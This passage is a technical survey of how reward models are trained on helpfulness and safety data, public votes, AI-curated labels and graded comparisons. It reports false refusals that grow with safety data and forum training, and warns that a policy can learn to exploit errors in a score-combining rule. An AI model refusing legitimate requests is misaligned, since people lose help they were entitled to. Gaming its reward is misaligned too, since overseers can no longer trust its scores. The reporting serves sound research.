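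Some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness remained whatever the mixing ratio. Crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred policies trained purely for helpfulness to policies trained for both, though the purely helpful ones were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Bai's team attributed the tension partly to how it had collected the harmlessness data, so better examples might reduce the conflict.

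Meta measured excessive refusal more closely while building the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its experiment varied the data used to tune the policy, so it doesn't directly test the preference model's own mixture. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and tested six amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 samples. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose steeply and average helpfulness scores stayed level.

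Meta then counted false refusals, where the policy turned down a legitimate request over an irrelevant safety concern, and found that they became more common as the safety data increased. Even with all the safety data, the rate was only about 0.05% on the ordinary helpfulness test. It was far higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. A developer who looks only at average helpfulness will miss these refusals, because ordinary test sets contain so few borderline prompts.

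### Training two preference models

Meta trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety. It reasoned that this would make the task easier, because a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response. Separate annotation tasks also let Meta give annotators specific guidelines for each.

Meta trained both models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model got all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and open datasets. The safety model's data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, and 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful when both responses were safe, where the choice presumably depends on which is more helpful. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data.

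| Held-out comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model had seen some of the other's data, so neither fell below chance. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons, which weakens the case for separation and suggests that one well-mixed model could have come close on both safety and helpfulness. Separation mattered more on pairs where annotators called one response significantly better. On those pairs, the safety model led by 94.3% to 89.9% on safety, and the helpfulness model led by 80.7% to 64.6% on helpfulness.

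Two models give two scores, and reinforcement learning needs one reward. Meta first converted each score to a number between 0 and 1, then applied this rule:

- if the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, use the safety score;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the chosen score back to its original scale and standardised it to balance it properly against the KL penalty. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses that fell below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. So on prompts without a tag, Meta's method would have scored many unsafe responses on helpfulness alone.

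A fixed threshold also requires scores that are meaningful on their own, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. To address this, Meta had annotators label each response in the safety data as safe or unsafe, and added a loss term that trained the safety model to tell them apart. In a test with the threshold set at 0.5, the share of unsafe responses the model caught rose from 73% to 90%. Accuracy on the safety comparisons also rose slightly, from 63.7% to 64.5%.

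Later projects have kept the separation but built the safety model differently. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs. It trained a safety model on single responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe, which avoids the missing zero point. DeepSeek assigned every general query to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so it did not need to combine two scores for one response. This works only if queries are assigned correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion, the latter trained on comparisons that experts had labelled for safety violations. Running the safety model adds roughly a tenth to the computing needed to score a response.

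A middle option is to have one network produce two scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, puts separate helpfulness and harmlessness outputs on a single 7-billion-parameter network. The training data combined 7,853 preference pairs with 13,802 responses that had absolute scores. This design avoids the need for a second network, but the two outputs share nearly all their weights, so training for one can still interfere with the other.

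A single mixed model is the simplest to run and needs the least compute. However, its trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is fixed at training time. If a policy turns out too cautious, the developer can change the prompt mix, but changing the preference model means retraining it. The model also returns only one number, so a low score doesn't show whether a response was harmful or merely unhelpful. Separate helpfulness and harmlessness models keep that information, and the developer can move the threshold between them in minutes. But the developer has to train and run both, put their scores on comparable scales and write a rule for combining them, and a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the rule as well as in the models.

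### Mixing more than two kinds of data

Preference models now usually have to judge code, mathematics and science as well as conversation, and many developers still train them on a single mixture of data. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains its preference model on 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 from HelpSteer2, a set of general human judgements, and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, which spans several subjects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses 26 million curated pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open models on all seven benchmarks, which cover safety and objective correctness as well as general preferences. A single model can evidently do well at all of these, but the rankings don't show whether specialist models trained on the same data would have done better.

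Su's team compared specialist models with a mixed model, using generative preference models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice between two responses. The team started with mathematics data, then added code data and finally safety data. Adding code did little harm, but adding safety lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.96 points, averaged over four test sets.

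Training on mathematics and code also interfered with safety judgements, lowering the model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.0%. Adding safety data then raised it to 82.2%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, three specialists averaged 81.3% when each judged its own subject, compared with 78.7% for the mixed model.

The team's remedy was to train the three specialists first and use them to train a single new model. The new model writes critiques, and the specialist in the relevant subject grades every token of them. Averaged over 12 test sets, this model scored 79.5%, about the same as the specialists' 79.1%, and adding safety lowered its mathematics score by only 0.97 points. On one test of creative writing, a subject outside the training data, it scored 65.0%, below the ordinary mixed model's 67.7%. The method also requires training three specialists in addition to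 the final model.

When a generative preference model's training loss is averaged over tokens, the subject with the longest critiques gets the most influence. Critiques of mathematics run long, so mathematics supplied 63% of the tokens the model wrote, code 22% and safety 15%. Su's team corrected for this by giving each subject a fixed share of the loss. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while mathematics gained only 0.1. In a scalar preference model, each comparison adds one term to the loss however long the responses are, so the mix can be balanced by counting comparisons.

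Other recent studies of mixing train the policy itself. Their best ratios don't carry over to preference models, but two of their warnings probably do. *Olmo 3* (2025), which trains an open language model with direct preference optimization, starts from 100,000 examples sampled almost evenly across subjects and finds this mix hard to beat. Raising the share of code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. The paper attributes this sort of result to the contrast between the paired responses, which doesn't always follow the subject of the prompt. Adding prompts on a subject therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns more about it.

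*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes policies trained on both mathematics and chat, in ratios of 1 to 1, 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. The mixed policies did worse than the best single-subject ones at all three ratios. So if two kinds of data conflict badly enough, adjusting the ratio only changes which subject the policy does worse on.

### Choosing a ratio

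Nobody has published a ratio that works for every dataset, but the experiments above suggest a reasonable way to find one.

1. Hold out a separate test set for each kind of data. Add a set of borderline prompts, some that sound dangerous but are safe and some that deserve a refusal, and report every accuracy separately.
2. Train one preference model on each kind alone and test it on the others. A result well below 50% means that the standards conflict and the ratio needs care. If the result is near 50% or above, mixing the data is unlikely to do much harm.
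3. Train a mixed model on all the data, weighted so that each kind has equal influence. Count comparisons for a scalar model and tokens for a generative one.
4. Try half and double that weight, at the size of model that will actually be used. Choose between the results according to which mistakes matter most in use. A plain average treats a missed bank robbery and a refused recipe as equally bad.
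5. Compare the best mixed model with the single-purpose models from step 2. If it is clearly worse, try a larger model before paying for the upkeep of two.
6. Train a policy briefly against the chosen model and track its scores on each kind of prompt. If the harmlessness scores reach the top of the range seen in the comparisons while helpfulness lags, read a sample of responses to sensitive but legitimate prompts. Where the policy is refusing too much, add helpfulness prompts to its training before retraining the preference model.

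## Adding cheaper data: public votes, AI labels and filtering

Most projects can afford only tens of thousands of comparisons from paid annotators, but cheaper evidence of what people like is plentiful. Forum users vote on millions of answers, and language models can label pairs for far less than people can. Neither source exactly matches the judgements a developer wants to predict, so the developer has to find out how much of what a model learns from each source helps it predict those judgements, and how much it has to unlearn.

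### Pre-training on public votes

Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference pre-training. They took a language model, trained it as a preference model on millions of public pairs, and then fine-tuned it on the few thousand comparisons they cared about. The public pairs came from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. Each of these edits gives a better and a worse version of the same passage.

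The obvious way to use such a pair is to train the model to score the better text, A, above the worse text, B. Askell's team got better results by "binarising" the data. They put a label in front of each text and replaced the single ranked pair with two new ones:

- GOOD:A should score higher than BAD:A
- BAD:B should score higher than GOOD:B

Each new pair contains the same text twice, so the model only has to learn which label fits that text and doesn't have to place A and B on a common scale.

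After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, models pre-trained on binarised pairs were on average about 5 points more accurate across seven tasks than models pre-trained on ranked pairs. After 5,000 comparisons the lead was about 2 points. The results varied considerably between tasks. The team thinks ranked pre-training gives the model a firm ordering of texts, which may be wrong for the target task, so fine-tuning first has to undo it. Binarised pre-training produces less rigid scores. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this explanation. Five of the seven tasks tested moral judgement, which has little in common with forum votes, so the advantage may be smaller when the target comparisons resemble the public data.

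With 500 target comparisons, preference pre-training clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, though less.

### Fifteen million votes

Askell's team tested each fine-tuned model only on data like its fine-tuning data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, tried the idea at a larger scale and tested it more widely. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. For each question they picked two answers with different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra vote. They say they follow Askell's binary approach, but the loss they describe compares the two answers' scores directly, and they report no test of the GOOD and BAD labels.

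They chose Stack Exchange after training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows accuracy without fine-tuning. The first column is for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, and the second is for questions with a checkable answer.

| Training data | Human votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
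|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Models trained only on the mathematics board predicted votes on general chatbot answers as well as models trained on all of Stack Exchange. The choice of forum therefore seems to matter more than the subject under discussion, perhaps because Stack Exchange moderates its content strictly. Developers can also keep pairs with close vote counts. Training on pairs one or two votes apart gave much the same results as training on pairs at least eleven apart, except on RewardBench, where scores were about 5 points lower with the close pairs.

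Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage first. The table gives the average change across 18 benchmark tests from adding the forum stage, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | 7B model: average change | 7B: tests that got worse | 72B model: average change | 72B: tests that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
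| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +2.6 points | 3 | +3.3 points | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +1.2 points | 4 | +1.4 points | 5 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +1.3 points | 1 | +0.3 points | 7 |

Forum votes helped most when the target data was scarce. With 800,000 target pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from them on average and did worse on 7 of the 18 tests, including a drop from 87.8% to 86.2% in mathematics. The largest single loss was in the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs, which fell from 91.8% to 89.5% after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. The team suspects that forum training makes a model too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer who uses forum data should test the model on such requests before and after training on that data.

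The gains were also uneven. After fine-tuning on the 7,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model improved by more than 8 points on two tests of code, where only one of the two answers works. It improved by 1.9 points on the Chatbot Arena votes, where no combination of model and dataset gained more. That is still a useful gain from free data. The model with the forum stage and 7,000 target pairs predicted 66.7% of the votes, compared with 65.1% for a model fine-tuned on the 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs alone and 68.1% for one trained on the 800,000 pairs alone.

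Some of the benefit carried over to a policy. The team trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's own comparisons, one with the forum stage and one without, and trained a policy against each. The policy trained against the model with the forum stage scored higher on all five in-house tests, by 1.1 points on open questions and 7.9 on code. The tests follow a method that uses an AI judge to compare answers, so they don't directly show that people would notice the difference.

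### Learning from text that nobody rated

Making a comparison from forum data requires two answers and some votes to rank them. Askell's team also tried keeping the better Reddit comment in each pair and replacing the worse one with text from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs worked better for some tasks, possibly because the test data also contained machine-written text.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no ratings in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage into an opening and a continuation. For each opening in a batch of 32 passages, the true continuation counts as the preferred response and the other 31 as rejected. The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

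Training on only 11 million tokens raised scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. These peak gains are measured against a weak baseline, the same language model with an untrained scoring layer. The finished model built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.2, while a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model of the same size, trained on curated preference pairs, scored 74.7.

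The wrong continuations had to be plausible for the method to work. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at the ends of sentences, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this is because each batch then mixed unrelated pages, so the model could reject a continuation just by noticing a change of subject. Allowing splits mid-sentence kept more passages from the same page in the same batch.

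The penalty on large scores mattered when the preference model had to choose among many answers. Without it, best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems improved at first, then got worse as N grew, and eventually did worse than picking an answer at random. A few bad answers with extreme scores can cause this, because a larger sample is more likely to include one. The trained models did well at picking and rewarding correct mathematics, matching or beating supervised models of similar size. However, they learn to judge whether a continuation belongs with its opening. This overlaps with judging correctness and relevance, but it doesn't help much in predicting which of two sound answers a person would prefer.

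### Filtering with another preference model

Public labels are noisy. One remedy is to run an existing preference model over the data and drop every pair where the model disagrees with the label. Wang and colleagues tried this with a 72-billion-parameter model. On Quora data, filtering raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% and on human votes from 60.2% to 62.2%. On Stack Exchange data, it added at most 2 points on any benchmark.

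The team then trained models on the pairs that the filter had rejected. These models scored between 16% and 25% on RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench, far below chance. The team concluded that the rejected votes were not random noise and that filtering mainly passes the filter's pattern of judgement on to the trained model.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the rejected votes were right, because training on pairs selected for contradicting a model will push the new model toward the opposite preferences either way. But the conclusion about filtering doesn't depend on the experiment, because every label left after filtering is the one the filter would have given. The human votes only determine which pairs stay in the set.

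### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

A filter is therefore only as good as its agreement with people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained filters on human-checked labels and used them to sort 40 million public pairs. These came from more than 40 sources, and over 99% of the pairs include text written by language models. The work was released in 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

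The first stage handled fewer than a million pairs, including all those that people had originally labelled, and ran for eight rounds.

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from a good answer, and how an annotator should decide.
2. Annotators check a small share of the pairs with these notes in front of them. They must use a search engine for factual claims, and may consult language models but not leave the decision to them. Their verdicts form the "gold" set.
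3. The team trains a preference model on AI-labelled pairs, called the "silver" set, and tests it on the gold set.
4. A search program looks for new pairs that resemble the ones the model found difficult. For a gold pair it got wrong, the program fetches eight similar pairs. If the model gave the right answer a 60% chance, the program fetches four, and at 90% only one.
5. Several language models label the new pairs and combine their verdicts. Their instructions include up to eight similar examples with the human verdicts. The new labels join the silver set, and the next round begins.

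The second stage sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It used two preference models, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-checked pairs. Language models, guided by human examples, judged a pair again only if the best model disagreed with its existing label. In the consistency check, a pair kept its original label only if the gold model agreed with it and either the best model or the language-model judges did too.

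This left 26 million pairs. As an experiment, the team reversed the labels on the 14 million rejected pairs and trained one model on all 40 million.

People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs in all. The true number may be nearer 100,000, judging by the annotators' weekly output over about nine months.

### Quantity against curation

The team used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of better labels. A model trained with 12 million added uncurated pairs did no better than the model trained on only the small starting set. The team also trained one preference model on nearly every popular public dataset combined. It averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

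The next table follows the average benchmark score over the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points when people had guided the filtering but almost nothing when they hadn't. A check of the second stage, in which annotators looked at samples of the pairs that different filters would reverse, suggests why. They agreed with 92% of the reversals by the two Skywork filters together, but with only 57% to 61% of those by older preference models. So roughly two in five of the labels that the older models rejected were right, which supports the Alibaba team's distrust of ready-made filters.

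The benefit of human annotation depended heavily on what the annotators could consult. In a separate test that started from a score of 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Most of the benefit came from careful checking. This may reflect the benchmarks as much as the annotators, since many of the test questions have a correct answer that a search engine or a calculation can settle.

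The final model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, correctly predicted 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes, against 64.2% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. It also beat the 75.7% reached by the combined labels of the language models that had labelled its data. The base model made a large difference, as Qwen3-8B reached only 70.6% when trained on the same 26 million pairs.

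About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early collection, were enough to beat that 70-billion-parameter model on average, which is the most encouraging result for a developer with a small budget. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests budgeting $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for an automatic check. Its example for a $50,000 budget spends half on 50,000 human labels, then proposes 500,000 guided AI labels plus several million automatic checks. The AI labels alone would use up the other half, leaving nothing for the automatic checks. Splitting that half evenly would buy 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million checks.

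### Correcting a biased labeller

The Skywork pipeline corrects labels before training, whereas *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the AI labels as they are and corrects for their bias at each training step. The method needs a small set of pairs with human labels, a large pool without them, and an AI labeller, or "teacher", that labels both. The training program compares the human and AI labels on the small set to measure how the teacher differs from people.

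Each step produces three gradients. One comes from the small set with human labels (g_human), another from the same pairs with the teacher's labels (g_small), and the last from the large pool with the teacher's labels (g_large). An earlier method, PP-SSL, combines them like this:

g_human + b × (g_large − g_small)

The teacher labelled both sets, so its bias cancels out in the brackets, and on average the model moves in the direction that human labels alone would give. The subtraction also removes some of the noise from having few human labels, but not all of it, however large the AI-labelled pool is, because g_human always has full weight.

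Frankel and colleagues let the program reduce the weight on the human labels:

a × g_human + b × g_large + (1 − a − b) × g_small

When a is 1, this is the earlier method. When a is 0 and b is 1, the model learns from the teacher alone. In between, the step keeps a fraction 1 − a of the teacher's bias in exchange for less noise. With a very large pool, the best value is:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the teacher's bias, S is the noise in the human-label gradient that the teacher's labels can't help remove, and n is the number of human-labelled pairs in the batch. If B² is one hundredth of S, then with 10 human labels in a batch, a should be about 0.09, so the model should mostly follow the teacher. With 100 labels a should be 0.5, and with 900 it should be 0.9. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so the program adjusts a and b during training to reduce an estimate of the total error.

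In the main experiment, the team trained only the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model, using Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pairs as trusted labels and simulated a teacher by reversing some of the other labels at random. In the hardest case, with roughly 800 trusted labels and a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

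Random reversals are a mild test because they don't favour any kind of answer and tend to average out. The team therefore also used real preference models as teachers, whose mistakes mostly involved features such as length and formatting. In this test, 5% of the pairs had trusted labels.

| Teacher | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
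| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels, which many developers would do by default, became worse than ignoring the teacher once agreement fell to 66%. ABC-Align was the most accurate in every row. Oddly, it did best with the second-best teacher and gained 5 points from a teacher that agreed with the trusted labels no more often than chance. Such a teacher's labels contain almost no information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage probably comes from steadier training. Its lead was smaller when the team applied it to direct preference optimization and trained all of a policy's weights. In that setting, it was 3 points ahead of PP-SSL with 5% trusted labels.

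The mathematics also holds only if both sets of prompts and responses come from the same source, so a developer should have people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pool. An old set of human comparisons on other prompts could give a misleading estimate of the teacher's bias.

### When the "human" labels come from a model

In several of these experiments, the "human" data did not come entirely from people. *WorldPM* calls all three of its fine-tuning sets human preference data, but an AI model labelled one of them, UltraFeedback. *ABC-Align* treats UltraFeedback's labels as the human ones in its policy experiment, and the Skywork set in its main experiment is partly synthetic. *ABC-Align*'s results therefore show that a few trusted labels can correct many cheap ones, but not how well the method would recover the choices of people, who disagree more and make different mistakes.

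*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared public datasets by training the same preference model separately on each. Trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the model predicted 69.4% of other votes from that site, the best result for any single dataset, but averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks. Trained on UltraFeedback's AI labels, it averaged 68.8 but predicted only 64.4% of the votes. The Arena data had the advantage of matching the test's prompts and voters. Still, a developer who chose between the two by average score would have picked UltraFeedback and got a model 5 percentage points worse at predicting human votes.

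AI labels are less reliable on subjective comparisons than on objective ones. When Skywork's team had language models relabel its gold set without human guidance, they matched the existing labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. Annotators had made the gold labels with AI-written notes and AI tools, so the comparison, if anything, favors the language models. More labels from the same AI judge don't help with this, because they repeat the same preferences, including any bias toward a particular model's writing.

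Curation also removes disagreement. Skywork's annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. For the rest, they followed guidelines a language model had written for each pair. The team acknowledges that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. This approach suits a preference model that has to recognise correct code, but the discarded pairs may matter most for predicting how people will react to advice or a poem.

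Cheap labels do less damage in training, where later human comparisons can correct them, than in the test set. If the same AI model labels both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, high accuracy shows only that the preference model has learned to imitate that AI. A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore set aside, for testing, a few thousand unfiltered comparisons from people working without AI help.

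## Choosing the loss and the form of the output

Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. They may also say how strong the preference is, rate each response separately or give a reason. The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only the preferred response, so a developer who has collected the other information has to decide whether a different loss, or a model that writes out its judgement, would make better use of it.

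### One comparison under seven training methods

Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. Responses A and B both give sound advice about light and water, but A also explains how to pinch off the flower buds. An annotator marks A "slightly better". The same annotator also rates each response separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 4, and gives A a 4 and B a 3. A half-trained preference model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, a gap of 1.5.

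| Training method | What it uses from the label | What one training step does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise loss | A won | Widens the gap, exactly as for "much better" |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | A won by one level | Widens the gap more strongly, because A has to lead by a margin of 1 |
| Scaled pairwise loss | A won by one level | Widens the gap, a third as strongly as for "much better" |
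| Soft label | A 75% chance that A is better | Narrows the gap towards 1.1 |
| Regression on ratings | The ratings 4 and 3 | Raises both scores towards 4 and 3 |
| Ordinal loss | The level "slightly better" | Moves the gap towards the range learned for that level |
| Written verdict | A won | Makes text that ends by choosing A more likely |

The margin loss, from Meta's Llama 2 project, subtracts a number from the gap before computing the loss, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by such a number, as if the training data contained each "much better" pair three times. Soft labels give a probability that A won instead of treating it as certain. In all three methods the developer picks the numbers by hand, and there is no particular reason for "much better" to count exactly three times as much as "slightly better".

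### Learning the levels from the data

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn these numbers. They use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for graded answers. On a seven-level scale, from "B much better" through a tie to "A much better", it has three cut-offs, c₁ < c₂ < c₃, and their mirror images below zero. If s is A's score minus B's, then:

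P(A slightly better) = σ(c₂ − s) − σ(c₁ − s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance of "much better" is 1 − σ(c₃ − s), and the chance of a tie is σ(c₁ − s) − σ(−c₁ − s). The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the level the annotator chose.

If the cut-offs are currently 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the gap is 1.5, the model gives "slightly better" a 23% chance and "better" a 32% chance. The chance of "slightly better" peaks at a gap of 1.0, midway between its two cut-offs, so training on the basil comparison narrows the gap. A plain pairwise loss would never narrow it, however large it became.

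The cut-offs need a penalty to keep them small. If every gap already falls in the right range, doubling all the scores and cut-offs keeps it there and lowers the loss, so both could otherwise grow without limit. As a penalty, the team added a multiple of the squared cut-offs to the loss.

Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ordinal loss with mirrored cut-offs had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark. Across the six trained models, it averaged 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, the best older method on that benchmark. On RM-Bench it averaged 63.8%, compared with 62.8% for the margin loss. These leads are small, and each result comes from a single training run.

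The ordinal loss has a clearer advantage in predicting how strongly people prefer a response. On 448 held-out comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the exact level of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5%. The team also fitted cut-offs to finished models trained with the older losses. The best of these predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7%. A developer who wants to predict strength should therefore train for it from the start.

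Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model made 35% fewer mistakes on RewardBench than a plain pairwise model, and that when it was wrong, the average gap was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Much of the difference in the gap may come from the scale of the scores, because the penalty on the cut-offs also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing limits the plain model's scores.

To test the method on bad labels, the team corrupted a share of the training data by either shifting labels by one level or replacing them with a random level.

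| Labels corrupted | One level off: RewardBench | One level off: RM-Bench | Random level: RewardBench | Random level: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. This never reverses a preference, because it can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie. The result suggests that accuracy depends little on getting the exact strength right, which weakens the case for modelling strength if accuracy is all that matters. The scores are also noisy, since corrupting all the labels gave a better RewardBench score than corrupting 75% of them.

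Random labels do more harm because three of the seven levels favour the wrong response. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the clear preferences. It lowered the RewardBench score by almost 4 points, although the paper describes performance with this much noise as matching the clean baseline. These tests covered only the ordinal loss, so they don't show that it handles bad labels better than the other losses.

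### Comparisons or ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested pairwise losses against regression on the same prompts and responses. NVIDIA's annotators had both rated and compared the responses, so each method could use labels collected for it. All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
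| Regression on ratings of five qualities | 92.4% |
| Plain pairwise loss | 91.5% |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled pairwise loss | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled pairwise loss | 93.7% |
| Written verdict, imitating annotators' reasons | 88.1% |
| Verdict only, no reasons | 90.0% |

Regression and the scaled pairwise loss did about equally well, and using one after the other did better than either alone. Helpfulness ratings and preference labels overlap but aren't identical. When annotators gave both responses the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Regression treats such a pair as equal and learns nothing from the preference.

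Regression produces scores that are meaningful on their own. A 4 means perfectly helpful and a 0 means not helpful, so a developer can keep only the responses in a dataset that score above 3. The scores of the team's best pairwise model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a cut-off on that scale would mean little.

The choice of loss probably matters less than the choice of base model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters, once with a pairwise loss and once with regression. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

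### How generative preference models learn

A generative preference model writes out its judgement. The simplest way to get one is to give an ordinary chat model instructions for judging. NVIDIA's team trained a model to imitate the reasons that annotators had written. It was less accurate than a model trained on the verdict alone, perhaps because a few thousand free-form explanations are a poor guide to how people choose.

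Three projects from 2025 instead trained the preference model with reinforcement learning, using it as the policy. The model writes several judgements of the same comparison, and training makes those with the correct verdict more likely. No one has to write the right reasoning, because the model can find whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their model on about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The model first classifies the request. If it is a mathematics or coding problem, the model solves it before choosing the better response. For ordinary conversation, it writes weighted criteria and applies them.

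With 32 billion parameters, this model averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for a model of the same size trained on the same data to give only the answer. The gain was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. Accuracy also rose as the team increased the limit on written reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

The reasoning can be persuasive but wrong. In one example from the RM-R1 paper, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and rejects one response partly because it lists "vision loss", which RM-R1 labels untypical. But vision problems are a recognised complication of the disease. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reasons behind it are correct.

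In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses. For everyday requests, they made the worse response by having a model answer a distorted version of the request, so they knew which response was better without asking people to judge. They also showed the judge each pair in both orders and rewarded it only if both verdicts were correct, because models that compare two responses often change their choice when the order changes.

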